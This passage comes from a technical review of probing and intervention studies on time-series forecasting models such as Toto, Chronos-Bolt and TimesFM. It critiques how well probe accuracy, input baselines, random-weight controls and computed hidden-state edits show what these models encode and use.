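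The study also lacks the comparison with random directions. Pagani and colleagues tested each result against the unaltered model and found most of the differences statistically significant, including the decrease of 0.16 Hz for block 0 (p = 0.012). These tests show that an erasure had a consistent effect, but they don't rule out that any small disturbance to the decoder would have had the same effect. With twelve comparisons, the block 0 result would also not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

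### Is the frequency stored redundantly?

Pagani and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of redundancy. They compare the small improvement after erasing block 0 to the "Hydra effect" in language models, where other components compensate when researchers remove one. They also suggest that nonlinear information and attention account for the gap between the highest error, 140.75, and the limit of 145.06.

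The table only partly supports the idea that several layers hold interchangeable copies of the band. If they did, erasing one copy should do little and erasing all of them should do much more. Erasing the band in all four blocks raised the error by 1.33 Hz, less than erasing it in block 3 alone. Erasing it in both block 3 and the output layer raised the error further than erasing it in block 3 alone, even though erasing it in only the output layer reduced the error by 3.46 Hz, the largest change in the table. These results show that the layers interact, but redundancy is only one possible explanation.

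Pagani and colleagues erased the band only in the decoder, where every block can read from the encoder through attention, so a later block could obtain the frequency from the encoder again. The eraser also removed only the average difference between low and high frequencies. It wasn't designed to remove the difference between 10 and 20 Hz, which are both in the low band, and the model needs that kind of information to continue a slow cycle correctly. Erasure should therefore have a small effect whether or not the decoder stores the frequency redundantly.

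The clearer finding is that, at the output layer, the probes were most accurate in the task with the highest boundary, which lies in a range where the model's forecasts failed completely. Yu, Maddix and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the failure. They compared Chronos-Bolt models with patches of 1 and 16 values on a series that combined a slow and a fast cycle. The model with the longer patches largely missed the fast cycle, and its attention mostly followed the slow one. They also found that a model trained on quantile loss, as Chronos-Bolt is, forecasts close to the median when it is uncertain. If the model cannot predict the phase of a fast cycle, the median is near the middle of the cycle's range, and the forecast flattens. The hidden states could therefore still contain the frequency even when the forecast shows no cycle.

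### Why the two studies disagree about frequency

Pandey and colleagues found frequency hard to recover, while Pagani and colleagues found it easy, but their tasks and models differed. Pandey's group probed MOMENT and Chronos for the numerical value of the frequency, in noisy series that could contain several sinusoids. Pagani's group probed Chronos-Bolt for whether the frequency of a single clean sinusoid was above or below a boundary.

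The choice of task alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose a probe estimates frequency with a typical error of 10 Hz. It would place a 60 Hz sinusoid below a 126 Hz boundary almost every time and make mistakes only near the boundary, where Pagani and colleagues found most errors. But the same probe would estimate low frequencies poorly, because it could not distinguish 5 Hz from 15 Hz. If a series contains several sinusoids, the probe also has to separate them before estimating the frequency of each. In a time-warped series, the local frequency keeps changing while the base frequency stays the same.

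Differences between the models could also contribute to the disagreement. Chronos-Bolt reads 16 values per token, so a single token contains a full cycle of any frequency above 32 Hz, whereas in the original Chronos every cycle spans multiple tokens. Running both tasks on the same hidden states, first with one clean sinusoid and then with noise and more components, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the prediction tasks.

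## Testing whether probes of Toto find more than the input already shows

The probe results in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* come from synthetic series whose trends and frequencies the researchers set themselves. With real series, it is harder to tell how much of a probe's success is due to the model. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, give the example of a computer system's request latency, recorded every few seconds, and its disk usage, recorded every few minutes. If a probe on a forecaster's hidden states tells the two series apart, the model may have learned to represent how often a series is sampled. But the series may also differ in how much they vary between readings, and then a classifier that reads only the raw values would do just as well.

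Hidden states cannot contain information that is missing from the input. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input constrains the activations of a deterministic model, so a comparison with the input is part of what a probing claim means. However, a model can make information easier to extract. Mavani and colleagues therefore say that Toto "knows" a label only to the extent that a linear probe on its frozen hidden states predicts the label for held-out series.

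### Toto, BOOM and the labels

Toto 1.0 is Datadog's forecaster for observability data, the measurements engineers use to monitor computer systems. It has 151 million parameters and twelve transformer blocks. Eleven blocks mix information over time, and the last mixes it between variates. Variates are the parallel series that one database query returns, such as the CPU load of each server. Cohen and colleagues released Toto with BOOM, the Benchmark of Observability Metrics, which contains 2,807 multivariate series and about 350 million observations.

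Mavani and colleagues probed four labels from BOOM's metadata:

| Label | Classes |
|---|---|
| Cadence (sampling interval) | short, medium |
| Metric type | gauge (latest reading), rate (events per second), distribution (a summary such as a percentile) |
| Domain | application usage, infrastructure, database |
| Cardinality (number of variates) | 1, 2–8, 9–32, more than 32 |

Each window holds 1,024 observations, or 16 patches. This length excluded 489 series, including all the daily and weekly ones. The researchers split the series five times into 500 for training, 421 for validation and 422 for testing, with no series in more than one group per split. The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states averaged over the variates. The hidden states came from the patch embedding or one of the twelve blocks, with three choices of token position, and the researchers used the validation series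 to pick the best of these 39 options.

They scored the probes by macro-F1. For each class, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's answers for that class that are correct and R is the share of the class that the probe finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Among BOOM's gauges, rates and distributions, about 67% are gauges, so a probe that always answered "gauge" would be right about 67% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only (0.80 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.27.

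### Where the hidden states beat the input

The simplest input baseline is a linear probe on six statistics of the last patch: the mean, standard deviation, share of zeros, mean absolute value, maximum absolute value and spread between variates. Mavani and colleagues also trained four models from scratch on the raw window. Three were small neural networks: a convolutional network, a patch transformer and a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes a series partly through its frequencies. The fourth was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) given 15 features, including spectral and autocorrelation summaries.

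| Label | Toto | Six statistics | Best raw-window model | Toto's margin over it | Resplits won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.409 | 0.633 (FNO) | +0.133 ± 0.063 | 5 of 5 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.498 (GBDT) | +0.047 ± 0.036 | 5 of 5 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.371 | 0.482 (GBDT) | +0.002 ± 0.040 | 2 of 5 |
| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.961 (FNO) | −0.490 ± 0.044 | 0 of 5 |

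Toto's apparent advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Toto appears to gain 0.357 on cadence and 0.113 on domain over the six statistics, but the cadence gain shrinks to 0.133 and the domain gain disappears when the baseline is the best raw-window model. The six statistics ignore the order of values within the patch, so they were unlikely to reveal a sampling interval.

The cadence result is the most convincing, although the reason for it is unknown. Mavani and colleagues suggest the label tracks regular patterns visible across the window. For example, 1,024 readings cover less than three hours at ten-second intervals, but three and a half days at five-minute intervals, which is long enough to include several daily cycles. Toto's training data may also contribute. According to Khwaja and colleagues, 78.5% of the telemetry used to train Toto 1.0 had ten-second intervals and only 5% had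 intervals of five minutes or more. The hidden states might therefore partly separate familiar series from unfamiliar ones. Repeating the probe on Toto 2.0 would help test this, because its training telemetry is more evenly mixed, with 47.1% at ten-second intervals and 35% at five minutes or more.

Cardinality, the number of variates, shows how much a score depends on what the probe reads. Averaging over variates removes the count, because an average of 60 vectors looks like an average of two. The count is easy to obtain from Toto's full state, which has a separate vector for every variate. The neural raw-window models could get the count directly from their input, because empty channels took the place of missing variates. The six statistics don't include the count, but the spread between variates is zero when there is only one, which identifies the smallest class.

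The margins may also slightly overstate Toto's advantage. Its probe uses a representation pretrained on trillions of values, while the raw-window models had to learn everything from 500 series. Mavani and colleagues left the rest of each training group, which originally contained about 1,965 series, unused. With all of them, the raw-window models might match Toto's probe, especially on metric type, where the margin is small. Mavani and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger raw-window model could change the results. The test groups also overlap, so winning all five resplits is weaker evidence than five independent wins would be.

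### What the other controls rule out

Three further controls replace something in Toto or in the labels and leave the probing procedure otherwise almost unchanged.

| Label | Toto | Random weights | Blocks in the wrong order | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
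| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

For the last column, the researchers trained the probe on shuffled labels and tested it on the true ones, which gives the score that class sizes and chance alone produce. The six-statistic probe scored lower than this on cadence, which confirms that it was a weak baseline for that property.

Language researchers use a related control to check for a different problem, memorisation by the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), every word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that learns these labels well is flexible enough to memorise, so its accuracy on real labels is weaker evidence of what the representations contain. Testing Toto's probe on series it has never seen also limits how much memorising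 can help.

One control replaces Toto's trained weights with random ones, which keeps the architecture, patching and input scaling but removes everything Toto learned. If the probe did equally well on this network, pretraining could not explain its success. A second control runs the trained blocks in the wrong order to test whether the weights help only in the order in which Toto learned them. Toto beat both controls on cadence, metric type and domain. On domain, training raised the score by 0.122, but only to the level that decision trees reach from the raw window, so a study needs input baselines as well as an untrained network.

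Untrained networks can be good feature extractors. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) trained classifiers on the frozen states of seven pretrained models and of the same networks with random weights. Pretraining raised accuracy by only 2.58 percentage points on average. MOMENT-Base reached 69.8%, compared with 68.4% for its untrained copies. On a shared set of 24 datasets, ROCKET, a classifier that uses random convolutional filters and no pretraining, averaged 75.4%, higher than any of the pretrained models.

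The strength of the input baseline matters on other tasks too. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) used the frozen states of six TSFMs, including Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0, to predict which future periods of a mostly empty series would contain any activity. Linear probes on the states beat linear classifiers on the raw history in 22 of 30 model-dataset pairs. Whether the probes beat gradient-boosted trees depended on the dataset. States from pretrained weights beat states from random weights for five of the six models, but for Timer, random weights did better on three of five datasets.

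A probe score measures what a linear probe can extract from one set of hidden states. Only the amount by which the score exceeds a good input baseline can be credited to the model's processing, and only the amount by which it exceeds the untrained network's score can be credited to training. Both margins can shrink if someone later finds a stronger baseline.

### Correlated labels and new data

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that word frequency correlates with part of speech in language. In BOOM, domain and metric type are moderately associated (Cramér's V of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1), while cadence is nearly independent of both.

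Mavani and colleagues checked for this by holding the other two labels fixed. Among infrastructure gauges, the cadence probe scored 0.697, compared with 0.586 for random weights and 0.485 for the six statistics. The metric-type probe kept a similar lead within short-cadence application series, but the domain probe's lead was small and inconsistent. The test groups had only 11 to 26 series per class. The researchers also did not retrain the raw-window models for this check, so the most important margin, the one over the best input baseline, remains untested within these groups.

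The probe for metric type did much worse when the researchers tested it on a domain withheld from training. Its average score was 0.281, against 0.220 for random weights, and scores ranged from 0.188 to 0.505 across domains. The probe may have learned what rates and gauges look like within particular domains. The probe for cadence held up better, scoring 0.654 against 0.511 for random weights.

Another probe failed on data from outside BOOM. It predicted coordination, which is the share of variates that move in the more common direction, counting only those whose mean shifts clearly in the next patch. If six of ten variates rise clearly, one falls clearly and three barely move, coordination is 6/7, or about 0.86. Without retraining, the probe had an average R² of −0.94 on 11 external datasets and −17.7 on four others. Predicting the mean would give an R² of zero, and an R² of −17.7 means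 the squared error was almost 19 times as large as the error from predicting the mean. The probe's fitted weights therefore don't transfer, but a probe trained on the new data might still find coordination in Toto's states.

Mavani and colleagues say the overlap between Toto's training data and BOOM is unknown. Cohen and colleagues, who built Toto and BOOM, say there is none, because the training telemetry came from production systems and BOOM came from a separate staging environment. But both datasets come from one company's software, so Toto may have been trained on metrics very similar to BOOM's.

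On the same resplits, probes of MOMENT-Base scored 0.632 for cadence, 0.499 for metric type and 0.437 for domain. All three scores were higher than those from random weights and the six statistics, but the study did not train raw-window models for MOMENT. The best raw-window models in the Toto test scored 0.633, 0.498 and 0.482. Their windows were twice as long as MOMENT's, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that MOMENT's states reveal more than the input.

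### Does Toto use what the probe reads?

Even if probes of Toto beat every baseline, that would not show that the forecast depends on the information they recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in a vision model that counts objects, probes could recover the count from certain tokens in the final layer, yet replacing those tokens no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing tokens changed the answer although probes could recover little about the count.

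To test whether Toto uses the information a probe finds, Mavani and colleagues chose a different label, future burstiness. It is the next patch's largest deviation from the window's median, divided by a robust measure of the window's spread. If a service handles a median of 100 requests per second with a spread of 15, a jump to 250 in the next patch gives a burstiness of 10.

The researchers took 40 calm target windows in each resplit and blended in hidden states from other series:

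h_new = (1 − β) · h_target + β · h_donor

For each target, they compared a donor from the burstiest quarter of windows with a randomly chosen donor. If Toto's forecast depends on the burstiness the probe reads, the bursty donor should usually produce the burstier forecast.

| Blend β | Share of targets with a burstier forecast under the bursty donor | Median error ratio, bursty to random donor |
|---|---|---|
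| 0.25 | 0.480 ± 0.086 | 0.969 ± 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.430 ± 0.046 | 0.952 ± 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.390 ± 0.127 | 0.903 ± 0.155 |

The bursty donor raised the probe's output more than the random donor in 65.5% of cases, but it produced the burstier forecast in fewer than half. Mavani and colleagues conclude that changing the probe's output did not consistently change the forecast.

This is a fair description, but it is weak evidence that Toto ignores burstiness. The probe's R² was only 0.106, against 0.111 for the six statistics, so burstiness fails the input test that cadence and metric type pass. The 65.5% figure is also not evidence about how Toto works. Because the probe is linear, the figure depends only on which donor had the higher probe score, and the random donor scored higher in about a third of cases.

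Another problem is that the forecast measure uses the median of 16 sampled forecasts. If Toto gives each future step a 10% chance of a spike, the median shows no spikes. Schoess and von Wangenheim describe the same effect in sparse series, where the median forecast is zero whenever an event has a probability below 50%. An upper quantile would better measure whether Toto predicts bursts.

Normalisation could even explain why the shares fall below one half. As in the crash transplants, the output takes on the target's scale. Past spikes give a donor a large standard deviation, so its ordinary fluctuations are small in standardised units, which could make a calm target's forecast flatter.

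The exchange also took place after the last transformer block, where only the output stage remains, so it could not test whether earlier blocks use burstiness to compute the forecast. The random donors were not matched to the bursty ones, so the two groups could differ in many other ways. Mavani and colleagues recommend that future tests match the donors, add sham exchanges and measure several properties of the forecast.

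Their version for MOMENT did match the donors, and intervened at layer 3. The bursty donor again raised the readout more often than the matched one, in 59% of cases, but gave the lower forecast error in only 37–41%. It is unclear why states from a burstier series should improve accuracy, the outcome measured here.

The study did not test whether Toto uses cadence or metric type, the two labels that probes of its hidden states predict better than the input baselines do. Cadence would be a good one to test first, since a daily cycle lasts 8,640 steps at ten-second intervals and 288 at five-minute intervals. Researchers could erase either the cadence direction or a random direction from Toto's hidden states and compare the forecast errors on series with daily cycles.

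## When a model encodes a parameter but its forecast does not follow it

*Dynamical Parameters* tests both the probe and the forecast for the same property, which the work on Toto's cadence did not. It gives nine frozen TSFMs synthetic series with a known parameter, such as slope or frequency, then measures how well a linear probe recovers the parameter from the hidden states and how the forecast responds when the parameter changes. Often the probe succeeds but the forecast responds weakly or in the wrong direction. For example, a probe on Timer-XL recovers the slope of a noisy line almost perfectly, yet a steeper rise in the history produces a steeper fall in the forecast.

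### Pairs of histories that differ in one parameter

The researchers wrote generators for thirteen "laws", such as a linear trend, a sinusoid, or a series that returns to its mean after each shock. To test the slope of a trend, they generate

x_t = b + St + ε_t

twice, with the same baseline b and the same noise ε_t but different slopes S. Suppose the slopes are 0.10 and 0.12. The noise is identical, so subtracting one history from the other leaves a straight line that rises by 0.02 per step. That line continues into the future, where it gives the reference change, Δy = y_B − y_A. The forecast change is the difference between the model's two forecasts, Δŷ = F(x_B) − F(x_A).

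In some laws, random shocks continue after the history ends. No forecaster could predict them, so the researchers set the future shocks to zero in both series. Most of the models read 256 values, and all of them forecast 16 values. Most tests use 32,768 pairs of series for each size of change.

The models are Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3, Toto 1.0, a small version of Moirai 1.1, Time-MoE, Timer-XL, Sundial and TTM-R2. Sundial is a decoder-only model that draws whole sample forecasts, and TTM-R2 is a small network with no attention and about 800,000 parameters.

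### Scoring the hidden states and the forecast

The first score, accessibility, is a ratio of two correlations:

accessibility = r / r*

Here r is the correlation between a linear probe's estimates and the true parameter on new series, and r* is the same correlation for a reference observer, a statistical estimator built with knowledge of how the series were generated. Noise limits how well any method can estimate a parameter, so accessibility divides r by r*. If r is 0.72 and r* is 0.9, accessibility is 0.8.

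The second score, the forecast response, measures how much of the reference change appears in the forecast:

u = (c(Δŷ) · c(Δy)) / (c(Δy) · c(Δy))

The function c subtracts the average over the forecast steps, and the dots in the formula are dot products. Suppose a change in slope should shift a four-step forecast by (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3) after centring. A forecast that moves half as far, by (−0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15), scores 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A perfect response scores 1, no response scores 0, and a response in the opposite direction scores below 0.

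This score does not measure any part of the forecast change that has the wrong shape, so a change of (−0.05, −0.15, −0.05, 0.25) also scores 0.5. The researchers therefore also report a centred error, ‖c(Δŷ) − c(Δy)‖ / ‖c(Δy)‖, which is 0.5 for the first forecast and 0.67 for the second. A forecast that does not change has an error of 1.

Even the reference observer cannot respond perfectly to a noisy history. Its average score for persistence in a mean-reverting series is 0.76. The main results are each model's average score divided by the observer's, so a model that scored 0.38 for persistence would have a normalised response of 0.5.

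### Accessible parameters and weak responses

Seven laws with a single parameter have a stable reference for both scores, which gives 63 combinations of model and parameter. Accessibility is above 0.95 in 42 of them, but the median normalised response across all 63 is only 0.46. Twenty of the 42 have a response below 0.5, including five where the response goes in the wrong direction.

| Parameter | Accessibility | Lowest response | Highest response |
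|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of a linear trend | 0.37–1.00 | −0.82 (Timer-XL) | 1.01 (TimesFM-3) |
| Frequency of a sinusoid | 0.49–0.80 | 0.03 (Moirai) | 0.64 (Chronos-2) |
| Persistence of a mean-reverting series | 0.90–0.97 | 0.24 (Moirai) | 0.85 (TimesFM-3) |
| Growth rate of an S-shaped rise | 0.99 | −1.02 (TTM-R2) | 2.33 (TimesFM-3) |
| Decay rate of a damped oscillation | 0.93–1.00 | 0.04 (Moirai) | 1.15 (Sundial) |
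| Persistence of a seasonal pattern | 0.63–0.93 | −0.01 (Moirai) | 0.71 (Chronos-2) |
| Width of a passing pulse | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06 (Moirai) | 0.62 (Chronos-2) |

Three models reverse the slope response even though the slope's accessibility is above 0.99 in each: Time-MoE (−0.45), TTM-R2 (−0.69) and Timer-XL (−0.82). High accessibility is not very informative for slope, because a linear baseline on the raw input values recovers it just as well. It is more informative for persistence, damping and pulse width, where the same baseline is close to chance.

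The forecasts also sloped the wrong way when the researchers gave these models single noisy lines, so the reversal does not depend on the paired design. The models may be forecasting a return to the series' average. After a long, steep rise, the latest values lie far above that average, so the forecast would have further to fall than after a gentler one. A probe trained to identify the law never labelled these three models' states for a trend as mean reversion. This shows that the states distinguish the two laws, but the later layers may not use that distinction.

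TimesFM-3 has the opposite combination, with the best slope response (1.01) and the lowest slope accessibility (0.37). This is because its detrending step lets the slope of strongly trending inputs bypass the transformer. This happened in 48% of the test histories, where probes found almost no trace of the slope at any layer. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a forecasting system lacks the information.

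Poor forecasting explains only part of the gap. In 49 of the 63 combinations, the model's ordinary forecasts had a lower error than a simple baseline on validation data. Before dividing by the observer's score, the median response was 0.64 in those cases, compared with 0.42 overall. Five of the 49 responses were still negative.

### How the test conditions affect the gap

Centring removes most of the effect of a change in slope. The researchers change the slope while keeping the average of the history fixed, so the line pivots around the middle of the history. When the slope increases by 0.02 per step, the 16 future values rise by 2.72 on average, but the difference between the first and last grows by only 0.30. A model that shifted its forecast to the right level without changing its shape would capture nearly all of the change but score zero after centring. The median response across the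 63 combinations is 0.42 with centring and 0.84 without it, so the models follow the level that a parameter implies much better than they follow the shape.

The results also depend on the range of parameters and the amount of noise. The main frequency test adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.43 to a sinusoid with an amplitude of 5, and the history can contain anything from a small fraction of a cycle to about 100 cycles. In a separate test with one tone, drawn from a range of 2 to 8 cycles, accessibility was at least 0.98 in every model. Six models had responses between 0.97 and 1.03, while Moirai, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL stayed below 0.3. This helps explain why Pandey and colleagues found frequency hard to recover and Pagani and colleagues found it easy. The average of 0.46 therefore depends on the particular set of tests used.

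The two scores also measure changes of different sizes. The growth rate ranges from 3 to 13, and a probe with a correlation of 0.97 has a typical error of about 0.7, but the changes within pairs are only 0.2 and 0.5. A probe can therefore rank series well across the full range without measuring the growth rate precisely enough to detect the change the forecast should follow. Because the two series in a pair share noise, the probe's errors on them should be similar, but the accessibility score does not measure this. Comparing the probe's two estimates within each pair would put both scores on the same scale.

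When a series has several parameters, a model's forecast can respond less to the one that probes recover better. This happens with a law for the temperature below the surface of a periodically heated material. Probes recover the heating frequency almost perfectly (0.98–1.00), but no model's response to it exceeds 0.56. Probes recover the diffusion time, which determines how slowly heat reaches the sensor, less well (0.62–0.89), yet six models respond to it at 0.76–0.96.

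### What the reference observer knows

The reference observer knows which law produced the series, its scale, offset and noise level, and, where relevant, its phase and other parameters. A TSFM receives only the history, so it has to allow for other explanations. Suppose a forecaster assigns 70% probability to a steady line and 30% to a process that will stay at its latest level. Its best average forecast has 70% of the line's slope, so its response is about 0.7 even if it has measured the slope perfectly.

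A response of 0.46 may therefore fall below 1 partly because a cautious forecast is reasonable, especially for a model pretrained on data in which long trends rarely continue. It does not show that the forecast fails to use 54% of the information the model encodes. A model can also score higher than the observer. TimesFM-3 scores 2.33 for the growth rate because its forecast changes in roughly the right shape but by far too much.

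Caution cannot easily explain a reversed response when the series really is a line, but it could explain one on real data. The researchers tested real data by adding lines and sinusoids to existing series. On hourly transformer data, the pooled response was −1.40 to a weak line and −0.62 to a line as strong as the series' own variation. With lines of that strength, the response was 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data. The reference here assumes that the added line will continue, but after a rise in transformer temperature, a forecaster may have good reason to expect a return to normal. A better reference for these tests would be a forecast based on how such series usually behave, made without knowing that a line had been added.

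### Computing the edit that would produce the right response

To find out why accessible parameters have weak effects, the researchers calculate what change in the hidden state would give the right forecast. They call this analysis causal geometry, where "causal" refers only to the effects of editing the state.

First they compute the Jacobian J, a table of how much each forecast value changes when each number in the hidden state changes slightly. They then find a short edit v that should produce the reference change:

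v = argmin ‖Jv − Δy‖² + κ‖v‖²

The constant κ sets the penalty for long edits. For example, a forecast of one value and a hidden state of two numbers might have J = (3, 4). The shortest edit that raises the forecast by 5 is then (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

Next they add the edit to the hidden state and run the remaining layers. The Jacobian is accurate only for small changes, so they often add a fraction of v and divide the resulting forecast change by that fraction. The median fraction is 0.19 for frequency and 0.11 for seasonal persistence. On new pairs, the median response is 1.00 and the median centred error is 0.06. The response is close to 1 partly because the researchers choose the fraction that brings it there on validation data. The low error is better evidence that the forecast change has the right shape. For parameters with small fractions, however, the test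 does not show that the full edit would work.

In the third step, the researchers compare v with the change in the hidden state when the model receives the second history instead of the first. The median cosine between the two is only 0.028, and 99.6% of the squared length of the hidden-state change lies in directions that J maps to zero, so that part of the change has no immediate effect on the forecast. They conclude that changing the input moves the hidden state in a different direction from the one needed.

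These two numbers are less striking than they look. A forecast of 16 values can depend on at most 16 independent directions in the state, which typically contains about 10,000 numbers in these experiments. About 99.8% of a random change's squared length would therefore lie in directions that don't affect the forecast. The cosine can also be low even when the forecast responds perfectly. In the example with J = (3, 4), a natural change of (4.6, −2.2) raises the forecast by exactly 5, but its cosine with the shortest edit is only 0.2, because most of the change lies in a direction that doesn't affect the forecast.

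Multiplying the natural change by the Jacobian gives a median response of 0.28, which is the more relevant result. But this product approximates the forecast change, so a low value adds little to the observation that the forecast responds weakly. It does show that the weakness is already present at the chosen layer, but not how it arose in earlier layers.

### Predicting the edit, and the limits of one steering vector

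Calculating the edit requires the true future change. To test whether the model's hidden state can supply the same information, the researchers find a small set of directions shared by the edits for many inputs. They then train a linear regression to predict, from the original hidden state, how far to move along each direction. On new series, the regression uses neither the Jacobian nor the true change.

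The control moves every state in one fixed direction, the average of the calculated edits. Two choices favor the control. The average comes from the test series themselves, and it is scaled for each series to the length of that series' calculated edit. The last column of the table shows how many pairs have a response between 0.8 and 1.2, a cosine of at least 0.9 with the reference change, and an error of at most 0.5.

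| Change | Median response | Median centred error | Pairs that meet all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second history as input | 0.42 | 1.06 | 8% |
| Calculated edit | 1.00 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Calculated edit, shared directions only | 0.93 | 0.18 | 88% |
| Predicted edit | 0.58 | 0.68 | 21% |
| One fixed direction | 0.23 | 1.06 | 3% |

The median response is 0.23 with the fixed direction and 0.58 with the predicted edit, which does better in 56 of 63 combinations. The fixed direction has an error of 1.06, so it typically leaves the forecast change further from the reference than no edit would.

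This suggests caution with steering methods that add one vector to every input, such as the difference between class medians used by Wiliński and colleagues. For some parameters, no single vector can work. For example, if two sinusoids have opposite phases, increasing their frequency changes their futures by exactly opposite amounts, so the average required change is zero. A single vector may be enough for a less precise task, such as adding a cycle to a flat line. But changing a 24-hour cycle to a 23-hour one without disturbing its phase requires an edit that depends on the series.

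In a smaller comparison of 16 combinations, the researchers also steered along a direction taken from the parameter's probe. The median response was 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the fixed direction and 0.59 for the predicted edit. The direction that best reveals a parameter can therefore be almost useless for changing the forecast. A map from the hidden state directly to a change in the output reached 0.45, so it achieved much of the predicted edit's benefit without altering the state.

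The predicted edit also has a weaker effect outside its training conditions. Its median response fell from 0.59 to 0.42 when the noise level changed, and to 0.16 with a different range of parameter values. The regression learned from thousands of true futures how to correct a particular kind of response. Its success shows that the hidden state contains information useful for this correction, but not that the model has an existing control for the parameter that goes unused.

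### Compact edits for the wrong target

Typically, 16 shared directions, about 0.26% of the dimensions in the edited state, preserve 90% of the calculated edits' effect. Because these few directions control the slope in thousands of series, they might look like a mechanism for representing slopes.

The researchers tested this by shuffling the targets. They kept the same histories, layers and Jacobians, but gave each history the reference change of another history from the same law. In 51 of 63 combinations, the shuffled targets needed as many directions as the correct ones. The correct targets were clearly more compact in only six.

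One reason for this result is that the forecast has only 16 values. If the Jacobian were the same for every input, 16 directions would be enough to produce any target the model can produce. The edits would then be compact because the output is short, whether or not the network had a component for slopes. An edit that is easy to find and works well therefore does not prove that a mechanism exists, since an equally easy edit can make the forecast respond to a change that never happened.

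Some of the structure does depend on the law. The correct targets were more compact than random changes of the same size in 40 combinations. The difference was clearer in longer forecasts. At 64 steps, the median number of directions was 64 for the correct targets and 512 for the random ones. But the shuffled targets have the same kinds of shapes as the correct ones, so this advantage reflects the family of possible responses rather than the link between a particular history and its future. A shuffled control would also be useful for steering vectors and transplants, where researchers usually compare the intended change only with no change or with random noise.

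### Measuring the response with a single number

Researchers can also study how a model's forecast responds to a parameter without looking inside the model. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) changed the parameters of six generators while keeping the noise the same, and gave the resulting series to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. They computed a single statistic, such as the dominant wavelength, for each 200-value history and each 200-value forecast, and compared the two.

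Both models preserved the wavelength of a nearly noiseless sinusoid at all six settings, from 5 to 100 steps. This agrees with their good responses to a single tone in *Dynamical Parameters*. The wavelength measure is coarse, however, because a Fourier transform of 200 values separates long wavelengths poorly. Forecasts with periods of 62 and 70 steps would both register as about 67. The measure also does not include phase, so a forecast could have the right wavelength and still peak at the wrong times.

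Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence. For autoregressive series with coefficient β, both models produced almost flat forecasts with a high estimated β. But a nearly flat forecast is the best one for most of these series. If β = 0.6 and the last value is 2, the ideal forecast is 1.2, then 0.72, then 0.43, and after twelve steps it is practically zero. An estimate of β from a 200-step forecast therefore mostly reflects whatever slow variation remains, and is weak evidence of the persistence the model inferred. The same problem affects their test of long-range dependence, which compared the roughness of a noisy history with that of a smooth forecast. *Dynamical Parameters* avoids this problem by comparing forecasts with an expected future instead of a noisy one. On that measure, the two models respond slightly too weakly to changes in persistence (0.79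 and 0.82), but the measure does not test whether they estimate its level correctly.

Their test of drift has a similar problem. The random walks drift by at most 0.05 per step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a drift estimate from 200 steps has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than any of the true drifts. Jander and colleagues prefer Chronos-2 because its forecasts stay closer to the drift observed in the history, while TimesFM-2.5 forecasts a drift nearer to zero. But when most of the observed drift is due to chance, shrinking the estimate towards zero may give better forecasts.

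The clearest failures occur on series that change direction. One generator produces a line that switches between rising and falling after a fixed number of steps. Chronos-2 stopped reproducing the pattern when each stretch lasted 50 steps or more, and TimesFM-2.5 did so at 25 or more. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that longer stretches also leave fewer turning points in the history, which has only one when each stretch lasts 100 steps.

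Another generator produces a series that climbs to a threshold and then drops to zero. TimesFM-2.5's forecasts did not reproduce this pattern when the threshold was 50 or higher. Under the published formula, the series climbs by about 0.24 per step and reaches only about 48 in 200 steps. If the experiment used those settings, the histories at these thresholds contained no drop, so the model could not have inferred the threshold from them.

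### Models that encode an effect and forecast an association

Bai's audit of models that accept covariates makes it easier to determine what a model could have inferred. In half of his tests, he cuts the link between the covariate and the confounder, a factor that also influences the outcome, as a randomised experiment would. He then has each model predict how the outcome would change if the covariate were higher. A model that has identified the causal effect should predict the same change whether or not the link is cut.

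Chronos-2 estimates a covariate's effect differently from randomised and confounded histories. When the true effect is 1 and the model sees only the confounder's past, its average estimate is 0.75 from randomised histories and 1.72 from confounded ones. The difference of 0.97 measures how much the confounded association influences its estimate. When the covariate has no effect, the model still forecasts an effect of 0.47 from confounded histories.

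Bai trained linear probes on the hidden states of two of the models to predict whether the covariate was randomised and how large the true effect was.

| Probe target | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised or confounded (accuracy) | 96% | 94% |
| True effect, randomised histories (R²) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True effect, confounded histories (R²) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Size of the confounding bias (R²) | about 0 | 0.15 |

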